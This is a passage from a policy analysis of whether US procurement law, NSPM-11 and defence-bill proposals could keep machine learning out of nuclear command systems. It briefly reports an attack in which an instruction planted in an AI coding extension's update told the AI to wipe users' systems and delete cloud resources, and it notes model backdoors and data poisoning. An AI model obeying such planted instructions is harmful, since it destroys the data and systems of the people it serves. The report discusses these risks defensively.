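The act also directs the Department to write the section 1513 requirements into its purchasing regulations and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a scheme for checking contractors' computer security (Ferraro, *CMMC for AI*). In July 2026 the Department of War suspended the scheme's next phase and told contracting officers to remove or revise its requirements in existing contracts. Even without the suspension, the scheme would have been a poor way to keep trained models out of NC3, because it checks the unclassified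 systems on which contractors store government information, not the products they deliver.

Section 1532 bans the Department from using or acquiring AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or from companies under foreign influence or control, and bans its contractors from using such AI (WilmerHale, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025). The act names DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models, and its parent company, High Flyer. Freshfields, a law firm, considers these companies the main target and compares the ban with section 889. The Secretary can grant waivers for research, training and evaluation, and for military activities that support functions such as counterterrorism. This waiver is considerably looser than the one for Huawei equipment because it covers military operations.

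Section 1532 would keep a DeepSeek model out of a missile-warning system. An American model with exactly the same technical weaknesses would be unaffected.

### Naming a supplier and naming a technique

A company has a name, an address and owners, so officials can put it on a list and bidders can check the list, though the dispute over Huawei's affiliates showed that this can be difficult. Listed companies can also go to court. In July 2026 a federal court in California made the Department suspend one restriction tied to its listing of Alibaba as a Chinese military company. Until the court ruled further, contracting officers could not refuse a bidder simply because it employed a firm that also lobbied for Alibaba.

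A banned company can sue or set up a subsidiary, whereas the difficulty with banning a technique is recognising it inside a product. A large language model is easy to recognise because it consists of a file with billions of numbers. A radar program with 40 numerical coefficients would be harder. An engineer might have calculated them from the physics of radio waves, or a training program might have adjusted them until the output matched a set of examples. The finished code could look the same in both cases, so an inspector would need the development records, which a subcontractor may not have kept.

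Congress relied on existing federal definitions of AI for its DeepSeek ban, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Those definitions are good enough for a ban that identifies products mainly by their maker, because few people will argue about whether a DeepSeek chatbot is AI. If a ban applied to every supplier, a contractor with a borderline product would have a strong incentive to argue that it isn't AI.

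The declarations used for Huawei equipment would still be useful. A contractor normally knows whether its own engineers trained a model, and it could require subcontractors to declare any models they trained. The "substantial or essential component" test would need to change, though, because a small trained model that filters data before an analyst sees it might seem minor but could filter out a critical report.

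A rule modelled on the Air Force's software manual could avoid some of the argument over definitions. The manual's reviewers ask whether they can read a program, trace it to written requirements and show that it does nothing beyond them, so they do not need to decide whether it counts as machine learning. Such a rule would also exclude badly written conventional software, and it would allow the small decision tree that Avin and Amadae's wording forbids. It is expensive to apply, but it addresses the weaknesses that make trained models a concern.

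Any of these rules would last longer in a statute than in a regulation. The current overhaul of federal purchasing rules follows a presidential order to remove provisions that are neither required by statute nor essential to sound procurement. Section 1656 survived the overhaul, and the Department would have needed Congress to drop it. The Department could remove an exclusion of machine learning on its own if the exclusion existed only in its regulations.

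Trained models would be harder to replace than Huawei equipment was. A programme could replace a Huawei router with another company's and carry on much as before, but it might find that no fixed-rule program did a trained model's job equally well. Its managers would then have good reason to ask for a waiver every year.

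## Does current United States policy keep AI out of nuclear command or bring it in?

Congress barred Huawei and ZTE equipment from nuclear command systems, but neither Congress nor any president seems to have published a similar ban on machine learning. The American rules that mention nuclear weapons protect human control over them. The most specific of these rules was in effect from October 2024 until June 2026, when President Trump replaced the policy behind it with NSPM-11, a memorandum directing the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

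| Rule | Legal force | What it restricts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review (2022) | Statement of government policy | Use, in the steps up to and including launch | A president can replace it at any time |
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Order within the Department of Defense | Development and fielding of autonomous weapons, through senior review | Update ordered in June 2026 |
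| Framework under Memorandum 25 (2024) | Instruction to agencies | Use, in the same steps as the 2022 review | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 defence act | Statute, worded as a declaration | Use that weakens nuclear safeguards | Still law |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Presidential instruction | Suppliers' control over the AI they sell; no nuclear limit in the public text | In force |
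| Senate bill S. 4784 (fiscal year 2027) | None until enacted | Development and fielding, through reviews | Apparently unfinished in early December |

None of these rules forbids officials to buy a trained model for missile warning, although a review could stop one.

### The promise of a human in the loop

The Biden administration promised in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. It had made a similar promise jointly with Britain and France three months earlier.

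The word "informing" extends the promise well beyond the launch order. Suppose a trained model labels a heat source as a missile, an officer checks the label against radar data, and the commander of NORAD then judges whether an attack is under way. This arrangement satisfies the promise because people take part in every important step. The promise is less clear for a model that discards most incoming reports before anyone reads them. An official who reads it strictly could argue that discarding a report is critical to informing the president, so a person must approve it, while one who reads it leniently could answer that a person still makes the assessment.

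On either reading, the promise limits how the military uses software. The Department of Defense could buy any model, provided people stayed involved when the model ran.

A separate Department of Defense rule, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the current version dates from January 2023. Designers must let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before fielding.

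The directive's review is the closest the older rules come to a check on purchases, because a weapon that fails it should never reach a production contract. But the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and a trained model in a warning centre would not need this review because missile-warning software does not attack anything. The directive would matter more for a machine that fired nuclear missiles by itself, but the president's exclusive authority already rules that out.

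### The 2024 framework and section 1638

In October 2024 President Biden signed Memorandum 25, the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which encouraged agencies to adopt AI. But the White House also published a framework that prohibited certain uses, including removing the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

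The wording came almost unchanged from the 2022 review, but its legal effect changed from a general promise about nuclear policy to an instruction to agencies about what they could do with AI. Under it, officials could not plan to let software assess an attack unaided, but they could buy the same software to advise a human assessor. The framework therefore allowed most of what Avin and Amadae would exclude, including trained models that filter reports or rank options for the president.

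Two months later, Congress declared in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The section covers how weapons function, how crews validate messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

All of these concern the path from the order to the weapon, which the Air Force's software manual already covers in much more detail. The list omits warning and decision support, although a broad reading of "safeguards" might include them. The declaration is also much weaker than the Huawei ban, because it gives a contracting officer no comparable ground for rejecting a bid. A programme office that wanted a stricter requirement could cite the declaration when writing one.

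### What NSPM-11 rescinded

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. Section 3(f) rescinds Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the 2024 framework, since the White House wrote it to carry out Memorandum 25. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, restore the framework's prohibition, or exempt nuclear command from the effort to adopt AI.

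It is still illegal for software to launch a nuclear weapon. Only the president can authorise nuclear use, section 1638 remains law, and the Air Force's rules still require deliberate human acts before a launch. NSPM-11 calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, which it defines as a "succession of individuals", and a program that issued its own launch order would not be one of those individuals.

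The rescission matters more for the steps before launch. Of these rules, only the framework contained an instruction about AI that required agencies to keep people involved in informing the president. The 2022 review contains the same idea, but it is a previous administration's policy, so the present administration can stop following it whenever it chooses. A secret replacement may exist, because section 3(d) orders a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues". Such a rule would still bind officials, but Congress as a whole, suppliers and other governments would find it harder to know what it required.

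### Buying models faster

Section 4(a) gave the Secretary of War and the heads of the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October 2026, to change their purchasing procedures. The aim is the "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors", so that government staff have tools as capable as those the public can use. Agencies must also remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI and look for missions where it would make them more effective.

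No passage requires anyone to put AI into nuclear command, and an official could conclude that AI would not improve missile warning or that nuclear certification is a necessary barrier. The policy still favours adoption. Where a commercial product is unsuitable for security reasons, the White House tells agencies that they may customise one or develop AI themselves, but it does not list leaving AI out as an alternative.

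The best support for a cautious official is in section 2(c), on assurance, which says that AI technologies must be "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". Current trained models often fail to do this when the data changes or an attacker crafts the input, so officials who demanded proof of robustness could keep most of them out of missile warning. However, the words "designed to be" suggest a lower standard, which a supplier could meet by showing that its engineers had tried to make the model robust.

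Much will depend on the test methods. The memorandum orders the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI, also within 120 days. A test that simulated a deliberate attack on a warning model would be much harder to pass than one that measured the model's accuracy on ordinary recordings. The memorandum does not specify which kind to use.

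Section 2(c) also requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. For nuclear command this is a sensible security rule. If a supplier could change the model behind a decision-support display overnight, a commander might see the options in a different order without knowing why. Anyone who broke into the supplier's network could make the same change. Avin and Amadae worried about civilian contractors for similar reasons, but they proposed leaving the model out of nuclear command.

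### The policies due by September

Trump set a deadline of 90 days, or 3 September 2026, for the classified annex, an update of Directive 3000.09, and a policy for governing AI in national security systems. Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's update was still pending in late July, and that people involved in the subject could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. No reissued directive seems to have become public since then, though the Department may have finished one without releasing it. The 2024 nuclear prohibition also seems to have no public replacement.

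The governance policy would be the natural place for a provision on nuclear use. But under the memorandum, that policy should resemble the rules for civilian agencies as closely as is appropriate. Civilian agencies don't run nuclear forces, so their rules don't cover nuclear use, and officials would have to add a provision deliberately.

The directive's update could matter for nuclear command if it changed the definition of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as an autonomous weapon system. Under that definition, a trained model that chose targets for a nuclear war plan might need senior review. A program that only recognised missiles probably would not, because it does not select targets. The wider definition would therefore affect planning tools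 more than warning systems, and it would still lead to review rather than exclusion.

Other documents show the Department moving toward wider use of AI. A January 2026 memo announced an "AI-first" fighting force. In April the military revised its doctrine for choosing targets, and Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new version describes future systems in which AI would start an action and a person would monitor it. According to the doctrine, the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

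The doctrine describes targeting in battle, so it is weak evidence about nuclear launch. But it does show that the military currently uses "human in the loop" to mean that a human initiates the action, which is stricter than having a person approve what the machine has begun. If officials applied that meaning to the 2022 promise, they would have trouble even with missile-warning software that uses no machine learning, since it already raises alerts automatically. More likely, they apply the phrase differently in different fields, which is a reason not to rely on it as a restriction.

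Conventional programmes could also affect nuclear decisions indirectly, as Shanahan warned. On the day of the Bloomberg story, the Pentagon announced AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting, including a network of AI agents meant to get information to commanders faster. None of the nuclear rules requires an official to check whether a report to the president passed through such a network.

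### How much a memo binds

The effect of even a published exclusion would depend on its legal form. In 2021 the Department sent its staff a memo with six principles for responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 GAO, the congressional auditor, published a survey of 10 officials working on 10 of more than 300 AI weapon and tool projects. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. However, four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after it was fielded.

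Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the document was only a memo, not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches staff about the principles had also filled just three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, when monitoring plans might not yet exist. Nuclear programmes also have a stricter safety culture and independent certifiers. Still, the survey shows that a principle can go unapplied when nobody turns it into a requirement for a particular system. Excluding machine learning from NC3 would probably need at least a binding instruction, and preferably also a certifying office with the staff to apply it.

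### Can a seller's terms keep AI out?

A company can also try to restrict a technology by refusing to sell it for certain purposes. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, wanted its contract to bar the military from using its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

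In response to the disagreement, Trump moved to end all federal use of Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to AP, that label is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic then sued.

Both sides have serious arguments. A developer knows its model's weaknesses and may have good reason to think it unsafe for a particular job. Contract terms are also normal in commerce, and the government can choose another supplier. The government's argument is that elected leaders and the law should decide what the military may do, and that a commander cannot base plans on a tool that a company might withdraw during a war. Such a withdrawal would be especially worrying in nuclear command, where a missing component could prevent a proper order from getting through.

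Anthropic's terms, as AP reports them, would have done little to keep its model out of nuclear command. They would have permitted a language model to summarise intelligence for a warning officer or rank options for the president, because neither use makes the model a fully autonomous weapon. A supplier could write a broader term that excluded all nuclear uses, but it would apply only to that supplier's models. The Department could buy a similar model elsewhere or adapt an open-source one, whose developer might have no contract with the government. Suppliers would also struggle to check how their models were used on classified networks.

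The dispute shows that the government regarded the terms as a real constraint, because it would hardly have fought so hard over them if it could ignore them. But the government had the stronger position, because it could withdraw its business from a company that depended on federal work and threaten that company's dealings with other customers and contractors.

NSPM-11, which Trump signed while the dispute was still going on, further strengthens the government's position. Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct has repeatedly been inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. It also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects officials to turn the memorandum's main policies into contract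 requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

Some limits on use may not violate these policies. Section 2(c) prohibits a company from being able to prevent the use of a system, which would clearly rule out a remote switch that turned off a model when someone asked about nuclear targets. But if the government promised in a contract clause not to use the model for nuclear targeting, the software would keep working, and the company would have to go to court to enforce the promise. A lawyer could therefore argue that the clause is compatible with section 2(c), although the government showed little willingness to accept such a clause from Anthropic.

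Section 3(b) could exclude a company for being too restrictive, whereas supplier bans normally exclude companies that might sabotage a system. The purchasing process that Avin and Amadae hoped would keep machine learning out of nuclear command could therefore penalise a seller for trying to do so.

### The defence bill for fiscal year 2027

Congress could settle the matter by statute through the annual defence bill, which it worked on in the second half of 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The Senate committee approved its own by 18 votes to 9 on 12 June (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). Each chamber must pass its bill and then agree with the other on a common text before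 the president can sign it.

They had apparently not finished by early December. In a memo of 3 December, the Pentagon still planned to work with Congress that month on legal powers for a new autonomous warfare command, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The provisions below are therefore proposals that negotiators could change or drop.

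The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has more than a dozen sections on AI, but none of their titles mentions nuclear command. The most relevant title may be that of section 1653, "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense". It suggests a limit on the decision to use force, not on what the Department may buy.

Section 1647 would have a wider effect on purchases. It would set a Department policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", with appropriate human oversight, which is nearly the opposite of the 2019 proposal. But it would also put a review procedure similar to that of Directive 3000.09 into statute and extend it beyond weapons to other AI capabilities, with some exemptions. An AI missile-warning system that the existing directive does not cover could therefore need approval before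 prototyping and again before fielding.

The reviewers would look for several of the weaknesses that make trained models risky in nuclear command. Before prototyping or formal development, they would have to confirm that the system would be tested under realistic conditions, including possible adversary actions. Before fielding, they would have to confirm that there was a way to detect changes in input data that might cause the system to fail. Operators would regularly practice doing the work without the system and could report doubts about it without fear of reprisal. These measures would address distribution shift and automation bias more directly than any rule now in force.

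A strict reviewer could use them to refuse a warning model because nobody can reproduce the conditions of a large nuclear attack, while a more lenient one could accept a simulation. The section was also clearly written for weapons. For example, reviewers must check that a system completes "engagements" within the time and area a commander intended, which hardly applies to software that only detects missiles.

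Updates would be another weakness, because an approval would last three years and also cover a "substantially similar variant" of the approved system. A contractor that retrained a warning model on new recordings, with the same design and purpose, could plausibly call the result a similar variant, even though an attacker can introduce a backdoor during retraining. A rule intended to protect NC3 would have to require a new review after retraining.

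Section 1634 would require large AI contractors to describe how they protect their models and to report known or suspected poisoning, backdoors and theft. They would have to notify the Secretary of Defense within 72 hours of becoming aware of an acute risk to national security. These requirements would apply to companies with Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that used a model from a developer of that size. A specialist firm that trained its own small missile-detection model could fall outside them, though it might be a more likely NC3 supplier than the maker of a general chatbot.

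In section 1645, the senators list much the same dangers as NIST's catalogue, which the bill cites, including data poisoning and inputs crafted to deceive a model. They ask for an official to take charge of the problem by March 2027 and for a strategy by January 2028, about 15 months after NSPM-11's deadline for faster purchasing procedures. If both timetables held, the Department would be buying advanced models well before it had a strategy for defending them.

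The House version also combines promotion and caution. According to MeriTalk, it would create a programme to track and correct AI failures and vulnerabilities, from development through procurement to operation, and a framework to speed up the security approval and deployment of AI models on the Department's shared platforms. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate sometimes more rigid. She also reports that members of both chambers worry that the Pentagon has made too little use of its existing flexible purchasing powers. Lawmakers with that complaint may accept a narrow rule on launch decisions, but they seem less likely to ban an entire technology from the hundreds of systems that make up NC3.

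## Where would a procurement ban fail to reach?

If Congress banned machine learning from every system in NC3, contracting officers would need to know which software the ban covered. The existing federal definitions of AI conflict even on whether ordinary missile-detection software counts.

### Which software counts as AI?

In the U.S. Code chapter on the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), Congress defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people set. Such a system perceives its surroundings, builds a model from those perceptions through automated analysis, and uses the model to produce options "for information or action".

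Software with no trained model in it can meet this description. After a radar picks up a missile, a program has to estimate its path from readings that are all slightly wrong. One standard method, the Kalman filter, dates from 1960. It forecasts the next reading from the laws of motion and corrects the forecast when the reading arrives:

*new estimate = forecast + K × (reading − forecast)*

In this simple version, *K* is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the sensor is less reliable. If the forecast altitude is 100 km, the radar reads 104 km and *K* is 0.25, the new estimate is 101 km. The filter perceives a missile, models its path and predicts where it will go next, so it is probably AI under the statute, even though an engineer wrote every step. A ban on "AI" could therefore forbid decades-old tracking methods.

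The same chapter defines machine learning more narrowly, as AI that lets systems "automatically learn and improve" from data without explicit programming. An ordinary Kalman filter probably falls outside this definition. But engineers sometimes choose the filter's gain, *K*, by fitting it to recorded flights, which is learning from data on a very small scale.

The narrower definition is also unclear about the software a ban would mainly target. A neural network that detects missiles would normally stop learning when its training ended, so a supplier could argue that the delivered product cannot learn or improve. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) gives this argument some support because it describes AI systems, as defined in federal law, as continuously learning from new data. An official would more likely ask how the developer made the network, but the supplier would have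 grounds to dispute the ban.

Congress wrote a different definition into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, and Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces it. The definition names neural networks and machine learning, and includes systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like perception". The table applies all three definitions to four kinds of detection software. No official ruling on such software seems to be public, so the entries are inferences from the definitions' wording.

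| Software | AI (U.S. Code) | Machine learning (U.S. Code) | AI (2019 act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert when heat passes a fixed level | Probably not, as it builds no model | No | Probably not |
| Kalman filter with written equations | Probably | Probably not | Arguable |
| Fixed alert level chosen by a training program | Probably not | Arguable | Arguable |
| Neural network that no longer learns | Yes | Arguable | Yes |

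### Systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces

A ban also needs a list of the systems it covers, and entanglement makes that list hard to draw up because some systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described the dangers of entanglement in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). In a conventional war, Russia might attack an American satellite because it helps American conventional forces. If the satellite also watches for nuclear missiles, the United States loses part of its nuclear warning system, and its leaders may think Russia is preparing a nuclear attack. Acton calls this mistake "misinterpreted warning". A government that is losing its sensors may also fear that it must use its nuclear weapons soon or lose them.

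*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gives four reasons why the risk is growing. Conventional and cyber weapons have become better at damaging command systems. American nuclear command increasingly relies on shared equipment, and Russian and Chinese nuclear command probably does too. The United States has fewer backups than it had in the Cold War, because it cut costs. And all three countries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on the other side's command systems.

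The ban would not reduce the danger that Acton describes, because a satellite with no trained models would be just as tempting a target. Avin and Amadae use entanglement differently. Under the stricter version of their proposal, every intelligence system that serves both missions counts as nuclear.

That version could cover a large part of conventional intelligence. If contributing to NORAD's Pathfinder tool made a sensor count as nuclear, the exclusion would apply to all 300-plus sensors that feed it, including commercial ones whose owners have many other customers. Project Maven, which searches surveillance images for potential targets, is a harder case. If nuclear planners consulted its results, the Department would have to remove Maven's trained models or stop the planners from using it.

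The list could also grow without anyone buying anything. Acton points out that early-warning satellites are probably the best existing way to detect the launch of boost-glide weapons, which are launched by rocket and then glide to their targets at high speed. As countries deploy conventional versions, satellites built for nuclear warning gain a conventional use. In 2019 Acton thought only one American early-warning radar, at Fylingdales in the United Kingdom, was likely to have a significant role against conventional ballistic missiles, but expected more to gain one if the missiles' range increased.

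Under the lenient version, officials would only need to assess the costs and risks of a trained model before approving it for a shared system. A model in a conventional programme could then filter the images that nuclear planners see. Part of this problem comes from classifying whole systems. If one satellite sends the same raw images to nuclear analysts and to Maven, the two missions share a camera but not a model. An official would have to follow the data to see whether missions share a model or only a camera.

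### Models that arrive inside other products

A buyer may acquire a trained model without asking for one. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying and property, bought software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment. According to GAO, the supplier included a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not required. Agencies can get new features quickly this way, but GAO warns that contracts without AI terms may leave them with unexpected costs and models that become less reliable over time.

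The maintenance-prediction tool, one of the five example components, could also acquire a model through a software update. A declaration like the one for Huawei equipment would not be enough, because a supplier could truthfully declare "no machine learning" in March and add a model in June. A contract clause banning machine learning would make that update a breach, but the Department would still have to notice it.

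A change to the software is harder to notice when the supplier runs it on its own computers and sells access, because the supplier can change the program without delivering anything. Officials told GAO that they often buy AI as a service. The Department also tells its organisations to consider existing commercial products and services of this kind before developing new software.

Even an update from a trusted supplier can contain something the supplier never approved. In July 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in Amazon's build process for Q Developer, an AI coding extension, and added an instruction to the official version telling the AI to wipe users' systems and delete their cloud resources. It failed only because the attacker had made a syntax error. According to War on the Rocks, an online publication on security, the extension had over 964,000 installations, and the altered version was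 public for two days. Programmers at a nuclear programme's subcontractors might install extensions from a public marketplace, even though the programme itself should not.

### Code that AI writes

Developers can also use an AI coding assistant to write a program that contains no AI. The finished program follows fixed rules, so a ban on trained models in NC3 would not cover it.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, sets rules for AI-generated code. Developers must treat it as "unverified input", check it for security flaws, safety problems and logical errors, and test it about as rigorously as human-written code. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to security or safety. Developers remain fully accountable for the result. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted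 software development*, takes this to mean that staff could be in trouble if things go badly.

Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. They keep this record with the software's other evidence, which includes a software bill of materials. This bill lists the program's components, and it must include those from outside suppliers and whatever those components depend on.

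These records would be valuable to an inspector enforcing a ban. However, the Department wrote the instruction to help teams adopt AI safely, and states in it that they should use AI to modernise software. The instruction has no separate rule for nuclear command, and organisations can request exceptions.

The wording also leaves a gap, because teams have to record models that helped to "generate or test" software, and a neural network inside a finished missile detector does neither. The bill of materials might list the network, or it might list only the library that runs it and treat the network as a data file. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a Department guide for software teams, describes a draft instruction with a separate AI bill of materials that would record models and training data. The final instruction requires only a record "analogous to" the ordinary bill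 of materials. It separately requires performance benchmarks and monitoring in operation for every "AI-enabled capability", so a team that followed it properly would at least know the network was there.

AI-written code is less worrying than a trained model in the warning chain, since reviewers can read it and trace it to a requirement, but this safeguard depends heavily on their willingness to reject it. At the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren Division, developers use an OpenAI model on an internal system to avoid exposing sensitive code or weapons data. In GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, the division's software modernisation lead, Leroy Mrozowski, says that teams reject about 70 per cent of the AI-generated code before it reaches production. That rate suggests that reviewers do scrutinise the code, but it does not show how many faults are in the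 other 30 per cent, or whether reviewers would notice a flaw that an attacker had designed to look like good code.

### Reports from outside the nuclear system

As Shanahan warned, an analyst can bring AI into a nuclear decision without touching a nuclear system. For example, an analyst might ask a chatbot to condense 40 reports on a rival's missile exercise into one page, and an officer might then copy two sentences from that page into a briefing for the commander of STRATCOM.

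Avin and Amadae exclude machine learning from crisis intelligence and assessment, so using a chatbot for either would break their rule. But the Department would have bought the chatbot as general office software, under a contract that doesn't mention nuclear weapons. A procurement ban limited to NC3 systems would give the contracting officer no reason to refuse the purchase.

Fortune (2026) reports that 1.5 million defence personnel, about 43 per cent of the workforce, were using commercial AI tools by June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that in May the Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks, where analysts do this kind of work. Neither source shows that AI-assisted text has reached a nuclear briefing, and a given user may only be drafting emails, but with so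 many users it would be surprising if such text never reached one.

Some companies also sell predictions directly to people who make strategic decisions. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that Rhombus Power won a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for "strategic decision making". It also cites a 2024 trade-press report that the company tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The article argues that such software could encourage "left of launch" operations, which try to stop missiles before launch through cyberattacks, sabotage or pre-emptive strikes.

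These claims are worth following up, but they are not yet good evidence of AI in nuclear command. They remain unconfirmed without the public award notice and the orders placed under the contract, which would show what the Air Force asked for and how much it spent. The headline figure may be a ceiling rather than a sum already paid, as in the four agreements GAO describes between the Department and leading AI companies in July 2025, each of which had a $200 million ceiling. More importantly, even if The New Republic is right about the contract, a platform for strategic decisions need not be part of NC3, so an official enforcing a nuclear ban might never review it.

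The New Republic also reports that 25,000 of about 32,000 predictions by one Rhombus product in 2023 were accurate, or 78 per cent. That figure means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Someone who predicted "no missile launch tomorrow" every day would be right far more often than that and would miss every launch. The company's best argument is its officials' claim to Politico that the software helped to calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for preparations for nuclear escalation. If that is accurate, a ban that did cover such tools would have a real drawback.

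### Routes around an ordinary contract

The Department can obtain software without a standard contract by using an "other transaction agreement", which lets it pay for research, prototypes and some later production largely outside the federal purchasing regulations. Companies that rarely work for the government like these agreements because they have fewer accounting rules and allow more freedom over intellectual property. GAO has found that they also risk reducing accountability and transparency.

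A ban that was only a clause in the purchasing regulations would not automatically apply to an other transaction agreement. A statute forbidding the Department to acquire the technology by any means would be stronger. This difference matters more now because the September instruction makes other transactions one of the two default ways to seek offers under the Department's preferred process for buying software.

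Prototypes create a second problem for record-keeping. The instruction does not apply to software that the Department of War funds as research or prototyping until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. A team could therefore train a missile detector for several years without keeping the record that the instruction would otherwise require. If the detector then moved into service, the team would have to reconstruct which datasets it had used, possibly after some of the staff had left.

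A ban on machine learning would normally be written into a program's requirements, so it could miss a program that is funded before those requirements are properly defined. Officials told GAO that the Department of Defense first funded Project Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted the capability as quickly as possible. They later found that they could not hold suppliers to account, and began adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts.

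A procurement ban would also miss systems that government engineers build themselves, such as NIPRGPT, a chatbot the Air Force developed with outside help for use across the Department. The government may contract for computing or advice, but no supplier delivers a finished product that a contracting officer could reject. Only a rule on fielding or certification would stop an in-house model from entering NC3. Waivers would be another way around the ban, as they are in the supplier bans.

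Classified programmes are still bound by statute, and the September instruction covers even highly restricted "special access" programmes, but fewer people can check whether they comply. The Department records classified systems in a central registry only up to the level of Secret, so any NC3 software with a higher classification would not appear there.

### Can the Department list the AI it has?

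To enforce a ban, officials would need to know where trained models already are. In 2022 GAO counted at least 685 AI projects in the Department of Defense, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022). The Army had about 232, of which 23 had become procurement programmes, and the Navy had 215, about 39 with procurement funding. Most of the rest were still in research, where a purchasing rule has little effect.

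GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the Department's first AI inventory left out classified activities and that officials had no overall plan for completing it. The Department later supplied a roadmap, and GAO closed its recommendation on the inventory as implemented. Another recommendation, to define which organisations are responsible for what in AI work, was still open in August 2025.

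The auditors' 2026 report on acquisitions used a classified list of over 200 AI-related activities. GAO's October 2026 survey drew on more than 300 AI weapon and tool projects. Each list counts something different, which suggests that the Department has no settled unit for counting AI. The totals therefore do not show that its use of AI fell and then rose.

Even a complete list of projects would not be enough to enforce a ban on machine learning in nuclear command systems. A project called "missile-warning upgrade" might contain 50 programs, one of which uses a trained model. GSA's chatbot shows that a purchase can include a model even when nobody would have thought to call it an AI project.

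### One message from sensor to president

An invented example shows how these gaps combine. A satellite detects a hot plume over the Pacific, and detection software on the ground raises an alert. A radar picks up the object, and a tracking program estimates its path. A shared communications satellite relays both reports to NORAD. Fusion software there combines them, and an analyst adds a page of background on the rival's recent exercises. The commander looks at a display, judges that an attack may be under way and joins the emergency conference. An adviser then briefs the president from notes prepared the previous week.

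The table follows the message under the exclusion that Avin and Amadae proposed.

| Step | Where a trained model could be | Does the ban apply? | Evidence an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite alert | Detection software | Yes | Source code, training records, a copy of the installed version |
| Radar track | Tracking filter | Depends on the definition | Notes showing how engineers chose the coefficients |
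| Relay | Network-management software | Unclear for a shared satellite | Bill of materials, log of every update |
| Fusion of reports | Fusion software | Yes | Source code, a list of all incoming data and how each source processed it |
| Background page | Analyst's chatbot | On paper, but not through the NC3 purchase | Chatbot logs, the original reports |
| Commander's display | Software that ranks or highlights | Yes | Supplier's declaration, build records, log of every update |
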